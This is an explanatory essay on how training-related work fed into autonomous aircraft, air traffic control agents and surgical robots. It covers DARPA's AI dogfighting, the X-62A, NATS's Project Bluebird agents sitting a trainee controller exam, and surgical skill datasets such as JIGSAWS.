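The Chinese story appeared ten months after a similar American result, which anyone could watch online. The American result came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme launched in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. DARPA wanted to turn pilots into commanders who could leave the manoeuvring and fighting to uncrewed aircraft.

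ACE started with dogfighting, close-range combat between aircraft in sight of each other. DARPA (2019) explained that new fighter pilots learn to dogfight because it is a demanding way to develop their performance and other people's trust in them, and that it wanted AI to go through the same stage. Here the agency borrowed the order of the pilot training syllabus, which it could do for free and without an AI tutor.

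In August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times in a row. The pilot, whose callsign was Banger, had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Pilots questioned how much the result meant for real combat. The simulation gave the agents their opponent's exact position, which real sensors can't provide, and Heron's agent relied on head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training flights.

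Another company in the trials, EpiSci, put its work to use within three months. In November 2020, it worked with Red 6, which makes augmented reality displays for pilots, to fly an AI opponent against a pilot in a real aircraft. TWZ's *Pilot In A Real Aircraft Just Fought An AI-Driven Virtual Enemy Jet* describes how Dan Robinson, the founder of Red 6, flew a small experimental aeroplane, a Berkut 540, out of Camarillo in California. His helmet display showed him a Chinese J-20 stealth fighter, which EpiSci's software, Tactical AI, flew in response to his manoeuvres.

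Without virtual opponents, air forces have to send up real aircraft to play the enemy, which is very expensive. A virtual opponent can't collide with anybody, so it needs much less proof of safety than software that controls a real aircraft. EpiSci's Chris Gentile made roughly this point when he said that autonomous systems that control fighters might lie in the future, but the technology was "ready now" for training.

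EpiSci's software went on to be among the programs that flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. EpiSci was also one of several companies whose programs later flew that aircraft with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board, according to Defense Daily's *Applied Intuition Acquires EpiSci, Creating Multi-Domain Autonomy Solutions Company*. DARPA then selected EpiSci and its partner PhysicsAI for a programme on beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. Trimble's *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* reports that the two would use the Tactical AI architecture, which shares its name with the software behind the virtual J-20.

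Autonomy research therefore came first, then a training product, then autonomous flight. It is much less clear that the training product helped with the last step. The shared name doesn't prove that EpiSci reused a trained model, because it could have kept the architecture and retrained everything in it. Gentile said the Red 6 flight showed that Tactical AI could work on a real aircraft with flight-ready hardware and sensors. That experience may well have been useful, since the software had to keep up with the position and movement of a real aeroplane. But EpiSci was already taking part in DARPA's work on AI dogfighting, so it had a route to the X-62A even without a training business.

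### The test pilots' flying simulator

The X-62A is the clearest case in which equipment for training people helped put AI in control of an aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy, Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) describes it as a one-of-a-kind training aeroplane, developed for the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It is a two-seat F-16 with software that can make it handle like other aircraft, so test pilots can experience various kinds of handling in the air without a fleet of planes.

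Those features also suit experiments with AI. The aircraft already accepted commands from a computer standing in for its normal flight controls, and its safety system returned control to a pilot if something went wrong. After an upgrade, it could take commands from an AI agent.

In the first half of December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights. AFRL says the flights served two programmes. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range, while ACE's agents dogfought simulated jets controlled by AI. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, and could revise an agent using data from a flight and fly it again within hours.

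The developers had trained these agents in simulation, so the flights tested how closely their performance in a real aircraft matched the simulated results. Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE, says in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that the team met no major problems but found some differences, as it had expected. The original plan was to try the software on smaller uncrewed aircraft before a full-sized jet. Hefron says the X-62A let the team skip that stage and save a year or more.

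In 2023 the aircraft fought piloted F-16s in what DARPA calls the first in-air tests of AI flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one at close range. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots on board never had to switch off the AI during a dogfight. Kohler does not say who won, so the published results show that the AI flew safely in close combat, but not whether it fought better than the pilots.

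The school supplied an aircraft, safety pilots and experience in introducing risky capabilities in stages. None of the published accounts mentions the AI learning from recordings of students or using the school's grading as its reward function. Only the simulated environment carried over from teaching students, in this case a physical aircraft that imitates other aircraft. AFRL also paid to modify the aircraft with autonomy testing in mind.

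The X-62A project has in turn benefited training, because the school uses it to teach students how to test AI, a skill that few test pilots had needed before. ACE researchers also measured pilots' bodily responses in jet trainers fitted with sensors, looking for signs of whether a pilot trusted an AI to handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle.

### Ordinary F-16s and the first production drones

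The X-62A is a single, unusual aircraft, but a programme called VENOM converts standard fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was flying an F-16 modified under VENOM. Engineers added a kit that connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and can take over by flipping a switch. VENOM grew out of ACE, and its aircraft will now fly experiments for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that selected EpiSci. AIR extends the work from single dogfights to groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range, where sensor data is less certain and the enemy may be trying to distort it.

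People also moved between the school and the autonomy programmes. James Valpiani commanded the Test Pilot School when Kohler reported on the X-62A dogfights, and by the time of the VENOM announcement he was running AIR at DARPA.

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is the programme closest to putting autonomous fighters into service. It will send uncrewed jets into battle alongside piloted ones. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production of two designs, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril. It planned to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, with a long-term goal of about 1,000 (Air Force Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

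The Air Force received a new FQ-42 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada that month (Singsit, 2026, *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*). On 1 December, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the test version had launched a real missile from its internal weapons bay at a virtual target.

These aircraft have no pilot on board, but they work under human supervision, and the Air Force calls them "semi-autonomous". Rules on autonomous weapons add restrictions that civil aircraft don't face.

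The Air Force buys the software that flies the mission separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six companies that may compete for this work over six years. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, received contracts for an initial six-month contest, and the Air Force intends to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful for combat and operators rate it well. Operators will therefore influence how much the supplier earns, although nothing suggests that their ratings will be used to train the AI.

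The six companies' histories give a rough idea of how much the earlier dogfighting work mattered. Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the winner of AlphaDogfight, in 2021 and flew software on the X-62A in December 2022. Shield AI (2026) says its Hivemind software is now flying on Anduril's test aircraft. Lockheed Martin was an industrial partner in ACE, and in February 2026 it tested an AI agent on the X-62A that evaded missiles (Stickney, *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*). *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that Collins had flown its system on the General Atomics aircraft by February 2026. DARPA did not name Collins or the other three companies among those it listed for the December 2022 flights. EpiSci, which had the clearest training product, is not in the pool of six, and neither is Applied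 Intuition, which bought it.

### What would have happened without the training market

If no air force had wanted to buy AI opponents for its pilots, ALPHA would have lost its immediate purpose, but AFRL would still have had reasons to fund research on drones that can fight, and Ernest's method already existed. DARPA would still have run AlphaDogfight because it was looking for autonomous combat software. EpiSci would have lost an early product. The X-62A would probably have made its first AI flights at about the same time.

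Publicly known spending on training is also modest, and most of it went to technology that uncrewed aircraft have no use for. MilitaryLeak's *Red 6 Was Awarded U.S. Air Force Contract* (2021) puts Red 6's contract for its augmented reality display at up to $70 million over five years. The published accounts don't separate training spending from autonomy spending, so nobody can calculate exact shares from them, but every step from AlphaDogfight to VENOM has a sponsor that openly wanted autonomous aircraft.

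Removing the Test Pilot School would have made more difference. Going by Hefron's estimate, DARPA would have lost at least a year without the X-62A. Its alternative was to try the software on small drones and then on a modified jet trainer. So an institution that trains people noticeably sped up autonomy, using an aircraft it already had, before AI was teaching anyone there to fly.

The much longer history of combat simulators provides a better argument for the importance of training. Air forces have spent decades building simulated aircraft, missiles and enemies so that pilots could practise, and learning machines need the same things. ALPHA's early versions trained against an older computer opponent, and ACE's agents faced simulated enemies even when they were flying a real jet. Without the earlier work on simulators, everything described here would have taken longer and cost more. But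 this shows the value of simulation in general, much of which also served research and the planning of weapons purchases. It gives little support to the idea that introducing an AI opponent for trainees brings the autonomous fighter closer.

A strong computer opponent can still show whether its skill is worth adapting to real aircraft, even if its buyers didn't ask about that. Heron's agent flew only in simulation, but AI agents were flying the X-62A just 28 months after it beat Banger. The skill was worth adapting, and most of the remaining work was on sensors, safety systems and the differences between simulated and real flight.

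### Tutors for air controllers and an AI that does their job

Fighter pilots depend on air battle managers, who watch radar and other sensors and tell them where the enemy is and where to fly. AI has been developed both to train these managers and to do their work, and in this case the two kinds of AI seem to have developed separately.

*Train, Adapt, Repeat* (Velling, 2025), published in the journal of a NATO centre for air power, argues for tutoring software that would run on an ordinary laptop. Students could use it to practise basic control without an instructor or a full simulator, both of which are in short supply in NATO. When NATO suspended basic controller training for a month during the Kosovo war in 1999, it took almost two years to clear the backlog.

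The tutor would contain models of correct procedures, what each student tends to get wrong, and when to step in with help. Students would speak to simulated pilots through a headset. The software would make the scenarios harder or easier as students went along, and track their gaze, pupils and voice for signs of overload. The exercises would begin with two aircraft against two that don't manoeuvre.

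Velling's main evidence is a 2022 trial in the US Air National Guard, in which airmen controlled 336 missions with an AI-supported system. The missions took 65 hours of labour, compared with an estimated 756 for the same amount of practice on a standard simulator with its support staff. This is a large saving in staff time, but it doesn't show that the airmen became better controllers, and Velling agrees that developers still need to make sure the feedback improves performance in real situations. Velling, a retired NATO instructor who now works for the company Vectrona, presents the software as support for instructors, not a replacement for them.

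Starsage, from the American company Raft, does the battle manager's work itself. During a military exercise in August 2025, pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s took direction from it over the radio, according to Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test*. It compared their check-in reports with the day's orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne to begin. When pilots asked about the threat, it reported a group of five enemy aircraft. The sensor feed was simulated, a human battle manager monitored every scenario, and pilots could ask for a human instead. Raft's *Automated, Voice-Assisted Battle Management* promotes it as a way to free battle managers for strategy.

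No public document connects Starsage with a tutor. Henry, in *Raft's StarSage Operates Across USAF Tactical Systems at PC-5*, traces it to an Air Force programme on battle management, and Velling's article doesn't mention it. Starsage came closest to training when Raft connected it to the Distributed Mission Operations Center, which links simulators at different bases so that crews can practise together. This gave the developers access to live pilots in a simulated battle, much as the Test Pilot School gave DARPA a suitable aircraft.

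The two systems also have opposite roles on the radio. A tutor has to play the pilots and notice a student's mistakes, while Starsage has to understand pilots and decide what to tell them. They could share speech recognition and a model of correct procedure, and a tutor's archive of student missions might help train a later version of Starsage. Henry writes that Starsage reproduces the decision patterns of human battle managers but does not explain how Raft captured them. Air forces were recording exercises long before anyone proposed an AI tutor, and such recordings are one possible source.

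## AI controllers sitting the exam for trainee air traffic controllers

Civil air traffic controllers do a similar job to air battle managers, but their purpose is to keep aircraft apart. In Britain, the college that trains them has also examined AI agents, using exercises from its own course and its instructors as examiners. The agents come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The project also built the digital twin of London's en route airspace.

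Project Bluebird set out to automate the controller's job, and its early documentation describes its vision as the first AI system in the world to control a section of airspace in live trials. Carvell and colleagues write that such automation still seems distant after half a century of research, and they blame much of this on academics simplifying the problem to suit their methods. An AI agent could do very well at such a simplified version of the task even if no controller would recognise it. The team wanted a version simplified by people who knew the job, which NATS already had in the first course it gives its recruits.

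### Five months in an invented sector

The course, Area Basic, lasts five months. Students learn about law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in the classroom. They also direct simulated traffic in about 30 exercises with an instructor's guidance, watching a radar screen and recording their instructions on paper strips. The traffic flies through Medway, a fictional sector (a block of airspace that one controller looks after) that NATS designed to produce challenging situations.

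Instructors grade every exercise on six competencies, starting with safety. "Controlling" means giving effective instructions, such as accurate headings and well-timed climbs, and "planning" means working out how to handle traffic before it becomes a problem. "Coordination" means agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. The last two are communication and "human factors", which includes a student's attitude and ability to recover from mistakes.

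The course ends with exercises the students have never seen. Those who pass go on to advanced training, and they must also qualify on the sector they will work in before they can control real traffic.

### Machine Basic Training

Researchers had already given language models the written exams for American doctors and lawyers, but a test of air traffic control has to run in real time. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting Area Basic into Machine Basic Training, holding 15 workshops for working controllers and instructors.

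The researchers started from the British regulations that list what a new controller must learn. NATS keeps an index that links each requirement to the lessons and tests that cover it, and practical exercises test 39 of the objectives in that index. The researchers left out the others, such as knowledge of aviation law, which students show in written and oral exams.

The researchers also reduced the six competencies to four, dropping communication and human factors. An agent sends its instructions through a software interface instead of speaking, and the digital twin fills in the flight strips for it. The agent has to deliver each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level, but the agreements are fixed in advance, so it doesn't have to negotiate them. The framework also lets researchers switch off the wind for agents that can't cope with it.

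These omissions make the machine's exam easier than the student's. A student has to talk to pilots, update the flight strips and look for the next conflict all at once, and some students probably fail because of the combined load.

The exam stays close to the original. The team rebuilt the practice exercises in the digital twin, where agents can run them as often as their developers like, but held back the final exercises. In the exam, an agent controls three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watches, marks each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report to justify the marks. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor can overlook an isolated mistake but not a repeated flaw in technique, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

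### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents took the exam. One of them, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts, studying training materials and discussing its practice runs with instructors. It uses a decision tree to choose between a main set of rules, which keeps aircraft safe and resolves conflicts, and a second set, which is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising level sooner. Hawk doesn't plan beyond its next instruction.

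Falcon is an optimiser. It describes each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints with a level at each, and searches for safe, efficient routes that end at the agreed exit. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first looks for the best plan for that aircraft alone. It then identifies the traffic in its way, and any further traffic that this affects, and plans for the whole group together.

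The search uses a standard method called CMA-ES, which works by repeated guessing. Write all the waypoints and levels of a plan as one long list of numbers, $x$. In each round the program draws a batch of candidate plans at random around its current best estimate $m$:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets how widely the guesses spread and the matrix $C$ sets the directions in which they spread most. The program scores each candidate and moves its estimate to a weighted average of the best $\mu$ of them,

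$$m \leftarrow \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{(i)}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the candidate that came $i$-th and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It then adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$ to favour the directions that have been paying off, and draws another batch. The method needs a score for every plan, but no examples of how a controller would have handled the traffic.

### The results

The first exam took place in January 2025, and Hawk sat it again in August after its developers had revised it. The table shows whether the assessors finally ruled each competency satisfactory:

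| Agent and exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon passed coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a requirement for every plan. It did less well on controlling because it looked for highly efficient paths, while the college teaches orderly and repeatable ones. Hawk's controlling looked more familiar to the instructors and earned higher marks on the individual runs, but not high enough to pass.

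Limited computing power was also a problem. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the instructor in real time. Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, blames this limit for the agent's failure and says its method was sound. The interview doesn't name the agent. The shortage of processing power suggests it was an optimiser, but Cannon also mentions poor teamwork, which doesn't fit Falcon, the agent that passed coordination.

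Hawk's developers used the written reports to revise it. In January, the assessor had found three cases of aircraft missing their exit levels, one by so much that it involved two other sectors. The assessor also thought Hawk dealt with conflicts through short-term plans and didn't always take the wider traffic into account. The developers changed its rules to make exit levels a higher priority, spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in good time. In August, every aircraft left at the right level, and the assessor noted that Hawk positioned aircraft early.

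This is rapid progress for seven months, but the second result may overstate Hawk's ability. Carvell and colleagues describe only three final exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on the ones it had failed, after its developers had read detailed accounts of what went wrong. The reported changes to Hawk are general and should help in any traffic, but measuring how much they help would require new exercises.

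### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

On the course, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In their comments on safety, the assessors recorded no breach of this limit by either agent, but both agents failed. Falcon's assessor noted several situations in which "safety was not ensured". Hawk's assessor listed one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

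Ensuring separation is a stricter requirement than maintaining it. Controllers learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if they never gave another. Let $h$ and $v$ be the horizontal and vertical distances between two aircraft, and let $\omega$ stand for one way that the uncertain things could turn out, such as the wind, the pilot's reaction time and the rate of climb. The rule can then be written as

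$$h(t,\omega) \ge 5 \text{ nautical miles} \quad \text{or} \quad v(t,\omega) \ge 1000 \text{ feet}$$

for every later time $t$ and every plausible $\omega$, with no further instructions. Maintaining separation only requires this for the one $\omega$ that actually happens.

Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000, and its path crosses that of another cruising at 32,000. A prediction may show that it will be well above the other aircraft when their paths cross. But if the pilot is slow to respond, or the aircraft is heavy and climbs badly, it could pass through 32,000 feet just as it crosses the other's path. A well-trained controller sends it to 31,000 feet first, which is safe however late or slow the climb is, and allows the rest of the climb once the two have passed.

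A reward function that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks for safety. The examiners failed them by a standard that can't be measured from the recorded distances, because an aircraft that avoided a loss of separation by luck leaves the same radar track as one that was controlled safely. The digital twin now calculates indicators of assured safety as well as counting losses. But the instructors' definition of assured safety is too nuanced for a single formula, and turning it into numbers will take several rounds of their criticism.

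A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, builds a similar test into its planning. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mallard tries out each plan in the digital twin before giving any instructions. It simulates up to an hour of traffic with different winds and slow pilots, and checks what would happen if the radio failed and every aircraft followed its last instruction for 15 minutes. If a conflict appears, Mallard picks a remedy from a list based on controllers' advice and simulates the whole sector again, repeating this until it finds a plan that is safe for everyone.

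Mallard's designers keep the search manageable by assuming that aircraft follow fixed GPS routes with parallel lanes on either side, instead of flying any heading the controller chooses. This simplification is more realistic than most because Europe and the United States are moving towards such airspace. Mallard has so far resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios, and Carvell and colleagues plan to give it the exam when it is more mature.

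### How well the examiners agree

An exam that relies on judgement is only useful if different judges reach similar conclusions. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors mark each of 19 half-hour runs in the twin, some by trainees and some by agents. The correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59 (Spearman's rho).

Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. This adds little to the average correlation $\bar{\rho}$, since for $m$ raters the two are linked by

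$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

and with seven raters a W of 0.64 implies an average correlation of 0.58. The researchers also shuffled the scores at random many times, and the shuffled versions never came close to the real agreement.

Instructors graded the AI agents as consistently as they graded the trainees. The approach would have failed if they had found a machine's style too strange to grade, which could easily have happened.

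In the exam, the final assessor guards against one unusually harsh or lenient instructor by reading the written evidence. For anyone who wants to turn marks into a reward function, averaging is a better solution. By the usual formula for pooling raters, the average of seven instructors who correlate at 0.59 has a reliability of

$$\frac{7 \times 0.59}{1 + 6 \times 0.59} \approx 0.91$$

so a reward function based on a panel's marks would be much less noisy than one based on a single instructor's. It would also take up a lot of instructors' time.

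### What the college supplied

Besides the exam, the college provided recordings of trainees' sessions, which helped the researchers check that the twin behaved like the college's own simulator. They replayed the trainees' instructions in the twin at the times they were originally given and measured how far each aircraft strayed from its original path. Instructors advised that errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally would be unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. On the three final exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the rest by hand.

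Hawk incorporates the instructors' knowledge, gathered from interviews and reports, much as ALPHA incorporates Colonel Lee's advice. The planned reward functions will also be based on the instructors' comments.

The trainees' recordings were used to test the simulated world, but neither agent learned from them. People wrote Hawk's rules, and Falcon works out each plan from scratch.

Developers who wanted to train a model to imitate a controller would probably start with the archive of real flights behind the twin, which includes the instructions that qualified controllers gave. It is far larger than the set of trainee runs that Pepper and colleagues describe, which has about 32 runs of each of the 31 practice exercises, or roughly a thousand in all. However, the trainee runs show dozens of people handling exactly the same traffic, which never happens with real flights. If the college's grades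 were attached, a model could learn from them what separates a good response from a poor one.

Bluebird is therefore good evidence that a training college can help automate the job it teaches. But the college used human instructors, not AI tutors. NATS could have supplied a syllabus, an exam and people to mark it even if its training had not changed since 1995.

### From the agents' simulator to human recruits

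In autumn 2025 NATS also used a version of its digital twin, called BLADE, to assess human applicants for trainee controller posts. NATS (2026) says this was the first time it had used the twin in a live recruitment process. Candidates handled realistic traffic while the software measured safety, efficiency and how much of the task they completed. Recruiters also looked at skills such as communication and situational awareness.

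BLADE shows how easily a simulator used for AI agents can be adapted for people. NATS engineers worked with the college and the recruitment team to configure the digital twin and give candidates secure remote access to it. Researchers had already built a screen like a controller's so that experts could watch the agents, and had written performance measures to score them, both of which recruits also need.

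No AI agent appears to have helped choose the recruits. NATS expects to add "AI-assisted insights" and predictive analytics later. It also says that BLADE's value will become clearer only when the first candidates have gone through the college and started work. If scores on this short simulated test turn out to predict success in the real job, NATS would want to know whether an agent's scores do too.

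### The live trial that has not been reported

Bluebird planned a "shadow" trial for 2026 as its next big step. According to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine Aerospace America, an AI agent would receive real-time data about aircraft over England and direct digital copies of them in the twin. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only out of the control centre, so the agent could not affect real aircraft.

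In an earlier trial using recorded traffic, an agent controlled the sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the sector above it and commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results "promising".

By early December 2026, no public report showed that the live trial had happened. In January, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described it as an aim and said that the ability to handle live data was under development. In a March update, NATS reported two awards for the project but did not mention a trial. The trial may have taken place privately, but a delay seems more likely.

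Even a successful trial would not fully close the gap between simulation and real air traffic control. Once the agent gave an instruction that differed from the human controller's, the simulated aircraft would diverge from the real one, and the agent would be working with the digital twin's prediction of how the aircraft would respond. The trial would test the agent on real traffic entering the sector, real weather and gaps in the data, but not on how real pilots respond to its instructions.

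There are no published exam results after August 2025. The most recent evidence is *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), in which controllers watched the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector and commented aloud. The study examined whether it helps to display the agents' plans and the aircraft they treated as relevant, so it didn't grade the agents. But the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.

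Some of the complaints were that Hawk was too cautious. It treated one aircraft as a threat to another because it was catching up at 12 knots, which would take five minutes to close one nautical mile. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have allowed to return to its own navigation. An examiner had earlier faulted Hawk for leaving too little margin. Both problems are failures to judge which risks matter, and making Hawk more cautious overall would fix only the lack of margin.

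Controllers could see Hawk's reasoning more easily than Falcon's, because Falcon gave complete plans for every aircraft, which were a lot to take in. Seeing an agent's reasoning didn't make them trust it, though. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as the agent repeated the same mistake.

For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British control rooms and found that controllers who don't know a colleague well fall back on their trust in the system that trained and qualified that person. An agent that has passed Area Basic might gain a little of this trust. It would be much less than a human colleague gets, since Area Basic is only the first stage of training and the agents skip a third of its competencies.

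Procter and Rouncefield say nobody has yet specified how such agents would be used. An agent might control a sector under a person's supervision, or make suggestions to a person who controls it. The first arrangement conflicts with an existing rule that British controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified.

NATS now describes the project in more modest terms than the original vision, saying on its *Project Bluebird* page that agents may in future help and "potentially advise" controllers. The change is partly about timing. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the researchers aimed to see how far they could get with an autonomous controller, then step back to uses that regulators might approve sooner. Marc Thomas of NATS told them that the team also wanted to keep "pushing the regulation for higher levels of automation".

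Outsiders can now build agents with *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's free, open-source version of the digital twin, and enter them in the project's public competition. A companion package, *bluebird-gymnasium*, provides environments for reinforcement learning. The college's exercises remain confidential, but Carvell and colleagues intend to publish an equivalent set. Expert marking is still scarce, and the safety results suggest that developers will miss it more than anything else.

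### An American tool that skipped the exam

In the United States, an AI tool went into use for live traffic in September 2026, and no public account connects it with controller training. The tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routing and Trajectories (SMART), uses software from Air Space Intelligence. Kavi and Demirjian (2026), in *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*, report that the $875 million system analyses airline schedules, weather and other possible disruptions, predicts where traffic will build up and recommends alternative routes.

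The FAA first used SMART, an AI tool that advises on managing air traffic congestion, at the three main airports around Washington. In November it was extending the tool to all 22 of its air traffic control centres, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). By then SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, only three or four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

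Unlike Hawk, SMART advises traffic managers, who try to prevent congestion across a region (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Controllers still give the instructions that keep individual aircraft apart. If SMART recommends a poor route, people can reject it, and following it would probably waste time and fuel. A poor instruction from Hawk could put two aircraft on course to collide. This difference in risk probably explains why SMART could be deployed nationwide while Hawk, which can run a simulated sector by itself, remains in the laboratory.

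Officials say SMART will not replace human operators, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI that gives controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman who had been sceptical of the tool, said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

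The promise is easy to keep for SMART, which doesn't separate aircraft and so couldn't take over from a controller. We can infer little from it about what the FAA would do with an agent that had passed a controller's exam.

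## From grading surgeons' movements to robots that operate

A surgeon who uses a da Vinci robot sits at a console and moves two handles, and instruments inside the patient repeat the movements. The robot has to measure the surgeon's hand movements to follow them, so it can also record them. In 2014, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci, published a collection of such recordings called JIGSAWS (JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set). They wanted computers to learn to recognise surgeons' gestures and grade their skill. Ten years later, a da Vinci at Johns Hopkins tied surgical knots by itself after learning from recordings of the same kind.

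Researchers made new recordings to train the robot rather than using records from training surgeons, and the largest collection now available for training surgical robots consists mostly of real operations. This is therefore a less clear case of surgeons' training records producing an autonomous operator than it seems.

### What JIGSAWS recorded

Eight surgeons repeated three exercises on a bench-top model. In *DESK* (2019), Madapana, Rahman and colleagues count 39 trials of suturing, 36 of knot-tying and 28 of needle-passing, about three hours in total. All three are standard in most surgical skills courses, according to *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments* (2021).

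Each trial has video from the robot's camera and 76 measurements taken 30 times a second. *Multimodal Transformers for Real-Time Surgical Activity Prediction* (2024) lists 19 measurements for each of the two handles and two instruments: three for position, nine for orientation, three for speed, three for speed of rotation and one for how far the grasper is open.

An annotator then divided the trials into gestures from a list of 15, such as pushing the needle through the tissue. Each trial also has a skill score. *A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (2025) explains that this is the sum of six marks from 1 to 5, so it runs from 6 to 30. The surgeons reported their experience with surgical robots, from under 10 hours for novices to over 100 for experts.

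With so few surgeons, a program can appear to grade skill when it has only learned to recognise each surgeon's habits, so researchers often test programs on a surgeon whose recordings were not in the training data. JIGSAWS is small and old, but researchers still use it. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026), for example, uses it for a new automatic grader.

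### Why one recording can train a grader or a robot

A trial is a sequence of images $o_t$ and movements $a_t$, where $t$ counts the moments from 1 to $T$. A grader learns to predict the examiner's score $y$ from the whole sequence, while a policy learns to predict the surgeon's next movement from the current image:

$$\hat{y} = f(o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}_t = \pi(o_t)$$

The same recording of a surgeon's movements can be used to grade the surgeon and to train a robot. Robotic surgery is especially convenient for this because the surgeon is already giving commands to a robot. To copy a surgeon operating by hand, someone would first have to work out the hand movements from video, then translate them into movements a machine could make.

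But a grader can manage with much less information. Sharon, Geftler and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery*, measured skill by the time taken, how quickly the surgeon rotated the instruments and how far the instrument tips travelled. If $p_t$ is the position of a tip, the distance is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t \rVert$$

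Skilled surgeons waste less movement, so a shorter path usually means a better performance. The calculation doesn't need images. A robot given only these numbers could not locate the needle.

JIGSAWS does include images, but *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) gives their resolution as only 640 by 480 pixels and notes that the camera never moves or zooms. Madapana and colleagues point out that the JIGSAWS team didn't deliberately vary the starting conditions. A robot trained on these recordings would have little preparation for a needle lying somewhere unusual. Sharon and colleagues warn that even for grading and gesture recognition, models trained only on JIGSAWS do not generalise well to data resembling real surgery.

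### Training exercises as tests for robots

Researchers who collected later datasets aimed at automation from the start. Rivas-Blanco, Pérez-del-Pulgar and colleagues (2020), in *A surgical dataset from the da Vinci Research Kit for task automation*, recorded 12 people doing three exercises from a commercial kit for practising surgical skills. The da Vinci Research Kit is a laboratory version of the first da Vinci, with electronics and software that researchers can modify. The 207 trials last more than eight hours in total. The researchers hoped the data would help automate tasks, as well as evaluate skill and recognise gestures.

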